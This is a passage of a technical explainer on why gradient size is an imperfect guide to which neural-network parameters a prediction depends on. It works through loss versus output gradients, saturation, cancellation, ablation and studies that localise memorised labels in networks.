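# Which parameters change a model's prediction: gradient size and effect on the output

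## What it means for a parameter to matter to a prediction

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as an image or text, into a prediction. The prediction depends on the input and on adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights, each written θ_i. GPT-2 XL, a language model used in much of the research on this subject, has 1.5 billion of them. People who want to explain or change a prediction usually ask which parameters matter to it. That question has at least four meanings, and the same parameter can rank first under one and last under another.

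### Scores, loss and gradient

The basic unit of a network, the neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, usually adds one more parameter (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice, the ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. The last layer produces a raw score, or logit, for each possible answer. To get probabilities, the network raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results. For example, logits of 5, 3 and 1 for three city names become probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016.

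Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. For a language model, the loss on one prediction is normally minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct next word. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the next word after "The Space Needle is in the city of", so the loss is 0.08. If the probability were 0.001, the loss would be 6.9.

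The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry, written ∂L/∂θ_i, is the rate at which the loss L rises as that parameter increases and the others stay put. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, moves every parameter a little way against its own entry:

θ_i ← θ_i − η · ∂L/∂θ_i

Here η is a small number called the learning rate. If a parameter's entry is 2 and η is 0.01, the parameter goes down by 0.02; if the entry is −2, it goes up by 0.02. The negative gradient is the direction in which the loss falls most steeply (Farhadi and Pratt, 2026, lecture slides). Training repeats the step many times on different examples. The entries change at each step because they depend on that step's examples and on the current values of all the other parameters.

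### Inside a language model

GPT-style language models predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle". Almost all current language models are transformers, which process this prompt roughly as follows.

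It first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer then adds two further vectors to the one it receives:

h(new) = h(old) + a + m

The term a comes from the layer's attention heads. Each head computes how relevant every earlier token is to the current one, takes a weighted average of information from those tokens, and adds the result at the current position. Only attention can carry information about "Space Needle" to the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. The term m comes from the MLP block (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network), which works on one position at a time. A first weight matrix expands the vector into a longer list, a nonlinear function acts on each entry, and a second matrix returns the list to its original length. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron in this block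 as a pair of weight vectors, one that determines which inputs activate the neuron and one that determines what an active neuron adds to the running total. After the last layer, the model computes the logits of all possible next tokens from the vector at the final position. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the full mathematics.

A component is a group of parameters that work together, such as a head, a neuron or a layer. Much of the research ranks components rather than single weights, partly because there are so many weights. The query is the prediction under study, made up of an input and the output whose change someone wants to measure. For the Space Needle prompt, that output could be the logit of "Seattle", or the logit of "Seattle" minus the logit of another city.

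### Four questions in one

An invented model, small enough to check by hand, shows how the meanings differ. It has four weights and multiplies each by one feature of the prompt. The sum of the products is the logit of "Seattle" minus the logit of "Portland", so the model answers "Seattle" when the sum is positive. Someone has just fine-tuned the model, that is, trained it further on new examples.

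| Weight | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Feature value on the query | Change in the sum if the weight becomes zero | Does the feature occur in other prompts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| B | 2.9 | 3.0 | 1 | −3.0 | yes |
| C | 0.5 | 0.6 | 4 | −2.4 | yes |
| D | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 | −0.3 | no |

The sum for the query is 5.7. Fine-tuning changed A by far the most, but A has no effect on this query because the prompt lacks A's feature. The output is most sensitive to C. Raising C by 0.1 adds 0.4 to the sum, while the same step in B or D adds only 0.1. Removing B lowers the sum the most. D stands out only in the last column, but it is the weight to change if the model should answer "Portland" here and keep all its other answers, because no other prompt contains the feature that D multiplies. Setting D to −6 brings the sum to −0.6.

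We cannot read such a table off a real network, because the layers are nonlinear and most weights affect the output through many other weights. Each question therefore needs its own measurement.

The most direct way to find which parameters training moved most is to subtract each parameter's value before training from its value afterward. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) compares saved copies of a model from before and after a stage of training and counts the parameters that stayed the same. Another method adds up the sizes of each parameter's gradients during training. The two methods can disagree, because a parameter that training repeatedly pushes up and then down by equal amounts has a large gradient total but ends at the value where it started.

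The history of the parameters matters to people who trace outputs to training data. Their task, training data attribution, is to score each training example's contribution to a model's behaviour. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) lists debugging, data curation, and credit and payment for the data's rights holders among the uses. But a training example contributed to the query's output only if it shifted parameters that the output depends on, and the output doesn't depend on A in the table. So attribution also needs an answer to the next question.

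**Which parameters is the output most sensitive to now?** The output gradient, ∂f/∂θ_i, measures how fast the query's output changes as one parameter moves slightly from its present value, where f is the chosen logit or difference of logits. Strictly, it holds only for very small steps. Comparing parameters also requires choosing what counts as an equal step, because adding 0.01 changes a weight of 0.02 by 50% but a weight of 5 by only 0.2%. *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) measures sensitivity to proportional changes instead, by multiplying each gradient by its weight. One practical use for such scores is mixed-precision quantisation, which saves memory by rounding weights. Engineers keep the highest-scoring groups of weights in high precision and round the rest more coarsely.

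Ablation tests which parameters the output depends on by removing a parameter or component and seeing what changes. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies this test to single weights. The procedure runs a model twice on the same text, once normally and once with the weight set to zero, and compares the next-token predictions at every position. The weight matters at the positions where the predictions differ most, and the rise in average loss over the whole text measures its overall importance.

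*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) gives a stricter definition, for small parts of a weight matrix. A part is causally important on an input if the model needs it to compute its output for that input. If the part is fully unimportant, removing any fraction of it, or all of it, should leave the output unchanged. The definition assumes that a network doesn't use all of its parameters on every input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) mentions two simple mechanical reasons to expect this. A ReLU neuron whose sum is negative outputs zero, so nothing downstream depends on it. A weight matrix may also respond only to directions that the current input's vector doesn't contain. In either case, a large weight can have no effect on the output for that input.

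Pruning, the removal of weights or whole components to make a model smaller, relies on this notion of need. *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to score every element by how much the network would degrade without it and then delete the lowest-scoring ones. According to *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026), pruning is the standard way to shrink small reasoning models so that they can run on users' own devices. However, people who prune care about average performance over many inputs, so they can accept losing a weight that only one rare query needs.

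Language models memorise some of the personal data in their training text. Retraining without that data costs too much, so researchers look for ways to make a finished model forget it, which they call unlearning. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) describes one approach, which is to find the neurons that store a passage and switch them off. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) note that any such search is hard to judge, because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a given phone number, and comparing two methods' answers shows only whether they agree. They therefore train invented people's details into weights that they chose beforehand. They also require that the model fail to give the details when questions are paraphrased, not just on the original prompt, and that its other answers stay the same.

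Researchers in knowledge editing explicitly ask which parameters are best to change. An editor might want the model to place the Space Needle in Paris, an example from Meng and colleagues, or to update an outdated answer. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) sets out three usual criteria. Reliability means that the edited model gives the new answer to the question the editor had in mind. Generality means that it also gives the new answer when the question is reworded, so "Who currently leads Mexico?" is also answered with Claudia Sheinbaum. Locality means that all other answers stay the same, so the capital of France is still Paris.

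Hase and colleagues turn these criteria into scores between 0 and 1. Their rewrite score is the rise in the new answer's probability divided by the largest possible rise. An edit that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8 scores 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. The paraphrase score is calculated the same way on reworded prompts. The neighbourhood score uses prompts about similar subjects, such as Marseille after an edit about Paris, and equals 1 when the edit doesn't change the new answer's probability on those prompts.

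None of these scores measures where the model stored the old fact. Hase and colleagues call it reasonable to assume that a fact should be changed where it is stored, but they test the assumption because a successful edit at one layer doesn't rule out an equally good edit somewhere else. An editor also has a reason to avoid parameters that strongly affect the answer to a query if hundreds of other answers depend on them too.

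### The assumption that large gradients mark important parameters

Many methods answer some or all of these questions with one quantity, the size of the gradient. A clear case is parameter saliency, a technique for finding the parts of an image classifier that are to blame for a mistake. Levin, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Where do Models go Wrong?*, give each parameter the score

s_i = |∂L/∂θ_i|

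where L is the loss on the one image under study. They describe their approach as using "gradient information of the loss function as a measure of parameter sensitivity". Their reasoning is that a large entry marks a parameter whose value suits this image badly, so that correcting it would reduce the loss most. Wang and Sato (2023), in *Understanding Parameter Saliency via Extreme Value Theory*, introduce the same score with the words "On the hypothesis that parameters with a large gradient magnitude are important".

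The hypothesis is partly right. If every parameter θ_i moves by a small amount δ_i, the loss L changes by approximately the sum of (∂L/∂θ_i) · δ_i. For equal small steps, the parameter with the largest gradient entry in absolute value therefore changes the loss most. Gradients are also quick to compute, because one backward pass gives the entries for all parameters, whereas ablating a billion weights one by one would take a billion runs.

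Researchers often use gradients to judge which parameters are important. In *GradPruner*, Huang, Cheng and Wang (2026) square the gradients from the first steps of fine-tuning, average them, and use the result to decide which layers of a language model to remove. They write that the importance of parameters is "reflected in their gradient update magnitudes". *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) counts a parameter as important if its value is large and it is "subject to significant and frequent updates during training". Both papers use a measure of how strongly training acted to change parameters in place of a measure of how much the model needs them. *PALS* (2026), a paper on pruning, describes a link between gradient size and the effect of pruning as "commonly assumed".

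Even the narrow use requires choosing which examples to compute the loss on. Levin and colleagues insist on examples held out of training, because once training has converged, the gradients on the training data are close to zero whether or not the model depends on the parameter.

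## The gradient of the training loss and the gradient of one output

Algebra explains Levin and colleagues' precaution. On any one example, the gradient of the loss with respect to a parameter is the model's error multiplied by how strongly its logits depend on that parameter. When the error is zero, the gradient is also zero, even if the logits still depend strongly on the parameter.

### Error times dependence

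Write z_k for the logit of answer k, p_k for its probability and c for the correct answer. Let y_k be 1 for the correct answer and 0 for all others. In terms of the logits, the loss introduced above, also called cross-entropy, is

L = −log p_c = −z_c + log Σ_j e^(z_j)

Now raise one logit z_k slightly. The term −z_c changes at the rate −1 if k is the correct answer and 0 otherwise, which is −y_k. The other term changes at the rate e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j), which is p_k. So ∂L/∂z_k = p_k − y_k. A parameter can affect the loss only through the logits, and the chain rule therefore gives

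∂L/∂θ_i = Σ_k (p_k − y_k) · ∂z_k/∂θ_i

In *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, Liu and Chang (2026) derive this formula for the weights of a classifier's last layer. Each p_k − y_k is the error for class k. If Seattle, Portland and Denver have logits of 5, 3 and 1 and Seattle is correct, the errors are −0.133, 0.117 and 0.016. The errors always add up to zero, because the p_k add up to 1 and so do the y_k.

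When the model is confident and right, every error is close to zero, and so is the sum. Suppose raising some parameter by one unit would raise the correct answer's logit by 3 and not change the other logits. The loss derivative for that parameter is −1.5 if the correct answer has a probability of 0.5, −0.15 at 0.95 and −0.003 at 0.999. The derivative of the logit is 3 in all three cases.

*Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (Geertsema and Geertsema, 2026) shows that for squared error and several other standard losses, the loss gradient is also the output gradient times the residual, the gap between target and prediction. Methods that square the gradient magnify the effect of the residual. When the correct answer has probability 1 − ε, the squared gradient shrinks in proportion to ε² (Wiest, 2026, *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint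 for Continual Learning*). Raising that probability from 0.95 to 0.999 cuts an example's contribution by a factor of 2,500.

On a computer the gradient can even be exactly zero. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, measure confidence by the margin

m = z_c − log Σ_(j≠c) e^(z_j)

which equals log(p_c / (1 − p_c)), the log-odds of the correct answer. The error on the correct answer shrinks roughly as e^(−m). Standard code rounds it to zero once m passes about 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic, or about 5.5 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. A margin of 5.5 is a probability of only 0.996. The derivatives for the wrong answers stay slightly positive.

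Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, observed this in small networks learning addition modulo 113. Without regularisation, a large share of training examples reached the rounding threshold, and accuracy on new examples stopped improving. The networks still answered those training examples correctly, so they were still using their weights despite the zeros.

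### Does the error factor matter in practice?

In continual learning, researchers train a network on one task and then on another, and try to keep the new task from overwriting the old one. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) scores each parameter's importance by averaging its squared loss gradient over the old task's examples, then penalises changes to high-scoring parameters. But it computes the scores at the end of the old task, when the network fits most of those examples well and their loss gradients are small. Liu and Chang mapped the scores of last-layer weights for images of a single class, and the map was almost blank, even for the weights that produce that class's logit.

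*Memory Aware Synapses* (Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues, 2017) had already avoided this problem by using the gradient of the network's output to score parameters. Its reasoning is that training brings the loss to a minimum, where its gradient is near zero, but doesn't minimize the function the network has learned. The method also doesn't require the correct answers.

In one of Liu and Chang's tests, a network learned 100 image classes and then five further groups of 20. Its final accuracy over all 200 classes was 9.7% with EWC, 25.5% with the output-based scores, and 38.2% with Liu and Chang's own method, which reverses the sign of the logits while computing the scores so that confident correct answers produce large errors. These results support the algebra less strongly than they first appear to, because a version of EWC that keeps a running total of its loss-gradient scores, with older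 scores fading, reached 27.0%, slightly more than the output-based method. Plain EWC and the output-based scores also tied at about 20% when the network learned the classes in five equal groups.

Wiest ran a cleaner comparison by dividing each example's squared gradient by the squared size of its errors, with a small constant to avoid dividing by values near zero, and leaving the rest of EWC unchanged. On a sequence of image-classification tasks, accuracy rose by 2.0 percentage points (95% interval 0.9 to 3.1). On a sequence of language tasks, the two versions performed about equally. The error factor does distort importance scores, but the evidence that this greatly hurts performance is mixed.

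### A model with two weights

Training doesn't use one example's gradient. It uses an average over many:

∂L_train/∂θ_i = (1/N) Σ_n Σ_k (p_nk − y_nk) · ∂z_nk/∂θ_i

where n runs over the N training examples. The query appears nowhere in this formula.

Suppose a model answers yes or no, and gives "yes" the probability p = σ(w1·x1 + w2·x2), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a single logit into a probability. Its current weights are w = (0, 0.981), and "yes" is the correct answer (y = 1) for both of its training examples. With one logit, the loss gradient is (p − y) times the input.

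| | Input | Logit | p | Error, p − y | Loss gradient for (w1, w2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | (4, 0) | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 | (−2, 0) |
| Example B | (0, 3) | 2.94 | 0.95 | −0.05 | (0, −0.15) |
| Mean | | | | | (−1, −0.075) |

The query input is (0.1, 3). Its logit is also 2.94, its probability is 0.95, and the gradient of its logit is (0.1, 3). The training gradient is 13 times as large in magnitude for w1 as for w2, while the output gradient is 30 times as large for w2 as for w1.

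For this query, the output gradient correctly ranks w2 above w1. Lowering w2 by 0.5 reduces the probability from 0.95 to 0.81, while raising w1 by the same amount increases it only from 0.950 to 0.952. The training gradient is larger for w1 because the model hasn't yet learned example A, which has little in common with the query. Example B closely resembles the query, but the model already predicts it correctly, so B contributes almost nothing to the training gradient.

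The ranking by training gradient also changes during training. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 moves the weights to (1, 1.056). The mean training gradient is then (−0.036, −0.061), so w2 ranks first. The query's logit gradient is still (0.1, 3). If training continued until the weights were, say, (3, 4), the mean training gradient would be about (−0.000012, −0.000009), yet setting w2 to zero then would cut the query's probability from nearly 1 to 0.57.

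The query's own loss gradient avoids these problems. At the original weights, it is −0.05 × (0.1, 3) if the correct answer is "yes" and 0.95 × (0.1, 3) if it is "no". In both cases w2's entry is 30 times as large as w1's, as in the output gradient. For a single two-way prediction, the two gradients always rank the parameters identically because they differ only by a factor that all parameters share. This factor matters only when someone adds gradients from several examples or when it rounds to zero.

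### Cancellation and convergence

Contributions to the sum can also cancel. For example, the training set could instead be 20 copies of the input (0, 3), 19 with the answer "yes" and one with "no". The training loss is then lowest at w2 = 0.981, where the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95. Each "yes" example contributes −0.15 to the gradient for w2, or −2.85 in total, and the "no" example contributes +2.85. The training gradient for w2 is therefore zero, although the query's logit depends on w2 as much as before.

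Language models face this all the time, because the same words can have different continuations. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, measured it in models with 14 million to 472 million parameters. For each parameter they compare the sum of the per-token gradients g_n with the sum of their sizes:

D = 1 − |Σ_n g_n| / Σ_n |g_n|

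D is 0 if all tokens push the same way and 1 if they cancel completely, as in the example with 20 copies. Using an approximation to the per-token gradients, they found that the average D was high from the start of training and peaked at about the point where the loss began to fall more slowly. The same measure, applied to the changes in each token's loss, rose from 0.5 to 0.95 over that period, which by itself cut the overall improvement tenfold.

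The gradients of individual training examples partly cancel when they are combined, and what remains often comes from unusual examples. *Are All Training Examples Created Equal?* (Vodrahalli, Li and Malik, 2018) tracked the gradients of 512 images of handwritten digits through training. The gradients all started at about the same size and shrank. By the end, only some of the images still contributed much to the updates, and the digits with the largest gradients were hard to read.

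Wiest created such examples by giving 5% of the training points in a small two-class problem the wrong label. After training, these points accounted for 78% of the total squared gradient. Dividing each point's gradient by the size of its error reduced their share to 5%. In such a model, a parameter's squared-gradient score mostly measures its effect on the loss at the few mislabelled points.

At convergence, the training gradient averaged over all the training data is close to zero almost by definition, since training stops making progress where that average is zero. (Penalties on large weights shift the stopping point slightly.) But engineers usually record the gradient on one batch of examples, which need not vanish. According to Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, batch gradients often approach zero on small image datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10.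 Language models usually train on each text only once, and the next word is never fully predictable, so their batch gradients stay large. In a 120-million-parameter language model, the overall size of the gradient more than doubled near the end of training.

Defazio traces the rise to weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step. In layers followed by normalisation (a rescaling of the layer's output), plain gradient descent drives the ratio of gradient size to weight size toward √(2λ/γ), where λ is the decay strength and γ is the learning rate, so the ratio goes up as the learning rate falls toward the end of training. Changing the decay to compensate removed most of the rise. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) also found that heavy weight decay sharply increased gradients late in training.

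If all the layers have reached the same ratio, ranking them by gradient size largely repeats a ranking by weight size, regardless of what each layer does for a particular query.

### More than two possible answers

With many answers, the query's loss gradient is no longer a multiple of every output gradient one might choose. It is still a multiple of one. Since L = log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin defined above,

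∂L/∂θ_i = −(1 − p_c) · ∂m/∂θ_i

The loss gradient therefore ranks parameters by their effect on m, the log-odds of the correct answer. In the example with three cities, m changes at the same rate as Seattle's logit minus 0.88 times Portland's logit minus 0.12 times Denver's.

Someone who wants to know why the model gives Seattle a higher logit than Denver might instead choose Seattle's logit minus Denver's as the output. Suppose one parameter raises only Portland's logit and another raises only Denver's, each by 1 per unit. Their loss derivatives are 0.117 and 0.016, so the Portland parameter's is about seven times larger. But the Portland parameter has no effect on the chosen output, while the Denver parameter lowers it by 1 per unit.

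The log-odds are often a reasonable output to choose. *TRAK* (2023), which presents a method for tracing predictions to training data, differentiates the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), instead of the loss because they are closer to a linear function of the parameters. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) compared the loss, the log-odds and the correct answer's logit for the same purpose in language models. The choice made fairly little difference, and the loss did slightly better than the other two.

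The formula also shows why parameter saliency can work with a loss gradient. When a classifier gets an image wrong and gives the correct class a probability near 0, the factor 1 − p_c is near 1, so the saliency score nearly equals the size of the log-odds gradient. The factor approaches 0 only when the classifier is confident and correct, so it is a problem only for explaining those predictions.

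Output gradients can also be misleading if the output is badly chosen. A parameter that raises every logit by the same amount has a large effect on Seattle's logit but no effect on any probability. Srinivas and Fleuret (2021), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that for this reason gradient maps of an image can be arbitrary even for a classifier that generalises perfectly. Using the difference between two logits avoids the problem because the shared shift cancels. Liu and Chang found a related fault in the output-based scores of Aljundi and colleagues, which use the norm of the logit vector. These scores give high importance to weights that affect a strongly negative logit, even though an answer with a probability near zero hardly affects the prediction.

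### The argument from large gradients, premise by premise

To get from "this parameter has a large training gradient" to "this parameter is important to the query", one needs roughly the following premises.

1. A small change to a parameter with a large training gradient changes the training loss a lot. This holds for equal small steps.
2. A change that affects the training loss also affects the loss on the query. Weight w1 breaks this premise, since its gradient comes from an example unlike the query. Mislabelled examples break it on a larger scale. Parameter saliency doesn't need it, because it uses the loss on the image under study.
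3. A gradient from one moment in training still describes the finished model. In the two-weight model, a single step reversed the order. Huang and colleagues depend on this premise when they judge layers by gradients from the first steps of fine-tuning.
4. A change that affects the query's loss affects the output of interest. This always holds for two-way predictions and for the log-odds of the correct answer. It fails for the parameter that moves only Portland's logit when the question is about Seattle and Denver.
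5. If the output is sensitive to a parameter, the model needs that parameter for its prediction. This can fail even with the right query, the right output and the finished model.

Pruning relies on the reverse argument, that a parameter with a small gradient can be removed with little effect. But a parameter that matters can also have a small gradient, either because the model already predicts the training examples correctly and confidently or because their gradients cancel. In the two-weight model, w2 has a mean training gradient of only −0.075, yet setting w2 to zero lowers the query's probability from 0.95 to 0.5.

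### Sensitivity and importance in the study of inputs

Researchers studying which parts of an input matter to a prediction had already found a gap between sensitivity and importance. They usually computed the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) did this for a photograph that an image classifier labelled "reflex camera" with a score of 0.9938. Most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. When they blacked out those areas, the score rose slightly, to 0.9966.

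Sundararajan and colleagues attribute this to saturation, meaning that the output is flat around the actual input. They dimmed 30 photographs in steps to black and recorded the score of the predicted class at each step. For most photographs, the score had already levelled off at a fifth of full brightness. Converting logits to probabilities flattens high scores, but the logits levelled off too, so using logits instead of probabilities doesn't solve the problem. They suspect that the gradients of important features are large early in training and shrink once the network has learned to use those features.

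"Gradients of Counterfactuals" proposes scoring each pixel by adding up its gradients along the path from a black image to the real one, weighted by the change in that pixel. The scores sum to the total change in the output. In a test on 150 images, blacking out the pixels with the highest scores lowered the output more than blacking out those with the largest ordinary gradients. The paper cautions that images with blacked-out pixels look unnatural, which could itself lower the output.

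*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) describes two senses in which a feature may be important. Changing the feature may greatly affect the output, or the feature may make a large numerical contribution to the output. In *Is Saliency Really Captured by Gradient?*, Yasin, Hare and Marcu (2024) tested the assumption that sensitivity and importance are the same, and found that gradients don't necessarily identify the important features.

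These experiments concern gradients with respect to pixels and other inputs, which can be very different from gradients with respect to parameters. In the two-weight model, the derivatives of the query's logit with respect to its inputs are the weights, (0, 0.981), while the derivatives with respect to the weights are the inputs, (0.1, 3). A failure of pixel gradients is therefore not direct evidence against parameter gradients. However, saturation can affect parameters in the same way. For example, the output 1 − ReLU(1 − w·x) equals 1 when w = 2 and x = 1. Its derivative with respect to w is 0 because small changes in w leave the ReLU at zero, but setting w to 0 lowers the output to 0.

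## Where training wrote and what the finished model relies on

A gradient describes one moment of training. An engineer could instead keep every gradient from start to finish, which looks like a better record of where a model stored what it learned. In plain gradient descent the gradients account for everything that happens to a weight. After T steps,

θ_i(T) = θ_i(0) − η Σ_t g_i(t)

where g_i(t) is the training gradient for parameter i at step t. The signed sum gives the finished weight exactly. The sizes of the gradients give much less, and there are two reasons why the parameters with the largest totals may not be the ones that hold a prediction afterwards. Later updates can overwrite earlier ones. Other layers can also carry the same information, and then the model no longer needs the layer that training changed.

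### What each update did to the query

Eichin, Du and colleagues (2025), in *ExPLAIND*, derive an exact formula that connects the record of gradients to one prediction. For plain gradient descent it reduces to

f_T(x) − f_0(x) = −η Σ_t Σ_i g_i(t) · q_i(t)

Here f_0(x) and f_T(x) are the query's output before and after training, and q_i(t) is the output gradient, averaged along the straight line from the weights before step t to the weights after it. The formula holds because, over one step, the output changes by its average gradient along this line times the distance moved, which is −η·g_i(t). The full version adds terms for momentum (a running average of past gradients) and weight decay. With the gradient averaged over 100 points on each line, the sums reproduced every classification decision of three small networks. With 10 points, they reproduced only 75% of the decisions of a small transformer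 that added numbers modulo 113.

Each term is a product, so even a large training gradient contributes nothing if the output gradient is zero at that step. In the four-weight model from the first section, fine-tuning moved A by 1.9 and the other weights by 0.1 each. The output gradients for A, B, C and D are 0, 1, 4 and 1, so the contributions are 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1. They add up to 0.6, the amount by which fine-tuning raised the sum (from 5.1 to 5.7).

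These credits measure what fine-tuning changed, which can differ from what the finished model relies on. B, for example, gets a credit of 0.1, but setting it to zero lowers the sum by 3.0, because B had most of its value before fine-tuning began. In a linear model whose weights all start at zero, credits recorded over all of training would equal the ablation effects. In real networks the two can differ even with a complete record, because the output gradient for one weight changes as the other weights change.

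The scores can still be useful for pruning. Eichin and colleagues added them up for each weight of a small digit classifier, kept the highest-scoring weights and set the rest to zero, except in the output layer. With 70% to 99% of the weights removed, accuracy was about as good as with a popular pruning method that retrains the network after each round of removals, and the outputs stayed closer to those of the original network.

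The scores depend heavily on when in training they are measured. In EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, most of the improvement up to about step 60,000 came through the MLP layers. The attention layers contributed more after that, so the layers would rank differently if the record stopped early.

### Image classifiers with wrong labels

Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) tested whether the layers with large gradients are the layers a network needs, in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* They gave a wrong label, chosen at random, to 10% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. If a network learns to label one particular frog a truck, it must have memorised that image, because it couldn't have learned the label from the other frogs. They trained their main network, a small convolutional network called ResNet-9, for 50 epochs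 (passes through the data), and by the end it gave almost all the mislabelled images their wrong labels. They repeated much of the work with a larger ResNet, a vision transformer and two sets of digit images.

Earlier researchers had concluded that networks memorise in their last few layers. Maini and colleagues first tested this by "gradient accounting". For every layer and epoch, they computed one gradient from all the clean images and another from all the mislabelled ones, and compared their norms (lengths). In every layer, the mislabelled tenth of the images contributed about as much as the clean nine tenths, or roughly nine times as much per image.

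They also measured the cosine similarity of the two groups' gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The network learned the wrong labels mainly between epochs 10 and 30. For most of that time the similarity was below −0.75 in all layers, so the two gradients were pushing the weights in largely opposite directions. Maini and colleagues take this as a sign that memorising wrong labels interferes with learning the right ones.

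Part of the pattern is arithmetic, however. Wherever the total training gradient is close to zero, the two gradients must almost cancel, like those of the 19 "yes" examples and the one "no" example in the previous section. With only 1% of labels wrong, the mislabelled images still contributed only slightly less than the clean ones. (With 99% wrong they contributed far more, so the arithmetic isn't the whole story.)

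Maini and colleagues tested whether every layer had memorised the wrong labels, as these gradients suggest. They rewound one layer of the finished network at a time, replacing its weights with the same layer's weights from an earlier epoch, and measured accuracy again. On CIFAR-10, rewinding a single layer to a point before epoch 30 generally did little harm to the memorised labels, even when it was one of the final layers, and even though the network before epoch 30 gave fewer than 20% of the mislabelled images their assigned labels. A few layers were critical, but they were critical for clean images too, and their position varied. In the larger ResNet, the critical layers were in the third group for CIFAR-10 and the fourth for handwritten digits.

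A rewound layer might still contain something it learned about the mislabelled images in the first epochs. So in another experiment they reset one layer to its random starting values, froze all the others, and trained the reset layer for up to 20 epochs on clean images only. For most layers, the network went back to giving nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, although the reset layer had not been trained on those images since its reset. The other layers must have contained enough information to produce those labels.

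If the wrong labels return after retraining, the network didn't need the old layer to remember them. But Maini and colleagues stress that the layer may not have mattered even if the labels don't return, because retraining can settle on a different solution. They saw this happen with layer 5 of a digit classifier, where accuracy on the mislabelled images rose above 70% during retraining and then ended below 10%. Retraining had reached weights that preserved most of the labels but didn't stay there.

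The same thing happened with correctly labelled images so unusual that a network tends to get them wrong unless it trained on them. These images contributed about as much gradient as the far more numerous typical ones. The network could still reach 100% accuracy on the unusual images after Maini and colleagues retrained any one layer on typical images alone.

All of these tests undo one layer at a time. *Reason to Rote* (2025) undid more at once, in models that had learned addition from data with some wrong answers. It took the outputs of the MLP layers from a checkpoint saved before the model memorised the wrong answers and inserted them into the finished model. This sharply reduced the memorised answers and hardly affected performance on new problems. The result is compatible with the single-layer tests because a layer's earlier output depends on the earlier weights of all the layers before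 it. Inserting that output therefore reverses much more of training than rewinding the layer's own weights does.

### A search that uses a better gradient

Maini and colleagues then looked for individual neurons. (In convolutional layers they counted a whole channel, which is one filter applied across the image, as a neuron.) For a given training image, they computed the gradient of

loss on this image − average loss on a random batch of training images

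in the finished network, switched off the neuron with the largest entry, and repeated the procedure until the prediction flipped. The second term steers the search away from neurons that the network needs for everything else. To avoid exploiting tiny quirks of one input, they averaged the network's predictions over five copies of the image with random noise added.

Flipping a prediction required removing an average of 5.1 neurons for 1,000 memorised, mislabelled images and 15.7 for 1,000 clean ones. Removing fewer than ten was enough for more than 90% of the memorised images. Accuracy on the rest of the training set was about 10% higher after the removals for memorised images than after those for clean images. The chosen neurons lay in many different layers, and their spread across layers was similar for both kinds of image.

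The search relies on gradients as much as gradient accounting does, but it computes them on the finished network, for one image at a time, with a penalty for harming other images. It recomputes them after every removal, then checks each choice by ablation. Gradient accounting adds up the gradients of thousands of images during training and never removes anything. The experiments show that using gradients to find what a prediction needs requires taking the gradient of the right quantity.

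The count of 5.1 is harder to interpret. Maini and colleagues conclude that a handful of neurons hold each memorised label. A low count could also mean that memorised predictions are less secure and almost any damage flips them, although the smaller effect on other images suggests that the chosen neurons are fairly specific. *Finding DoRI* (2025) gives another reason for doubt. It shows that very different patterns of activity inside a diffusion model, a type of image generator, can produce the same memorised image, and it calls the localisation of memorised images in particular layers an illusion. Switching off the neurons that one input uses may therefore leave the model with other ways to produce the memorised output.

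Maini and colleagues also found that they could choose in advance where a model stores memorized examples. They reserved a few neurons for each training example and kept them active only when that example came up. Switching off all of these neurons after training cut accuracy on mislabelled CIFAR-10 images from 99.3% to 3.1%, and on clean training images from 99.9% to 90.8%.

### Recording every update of a small language model

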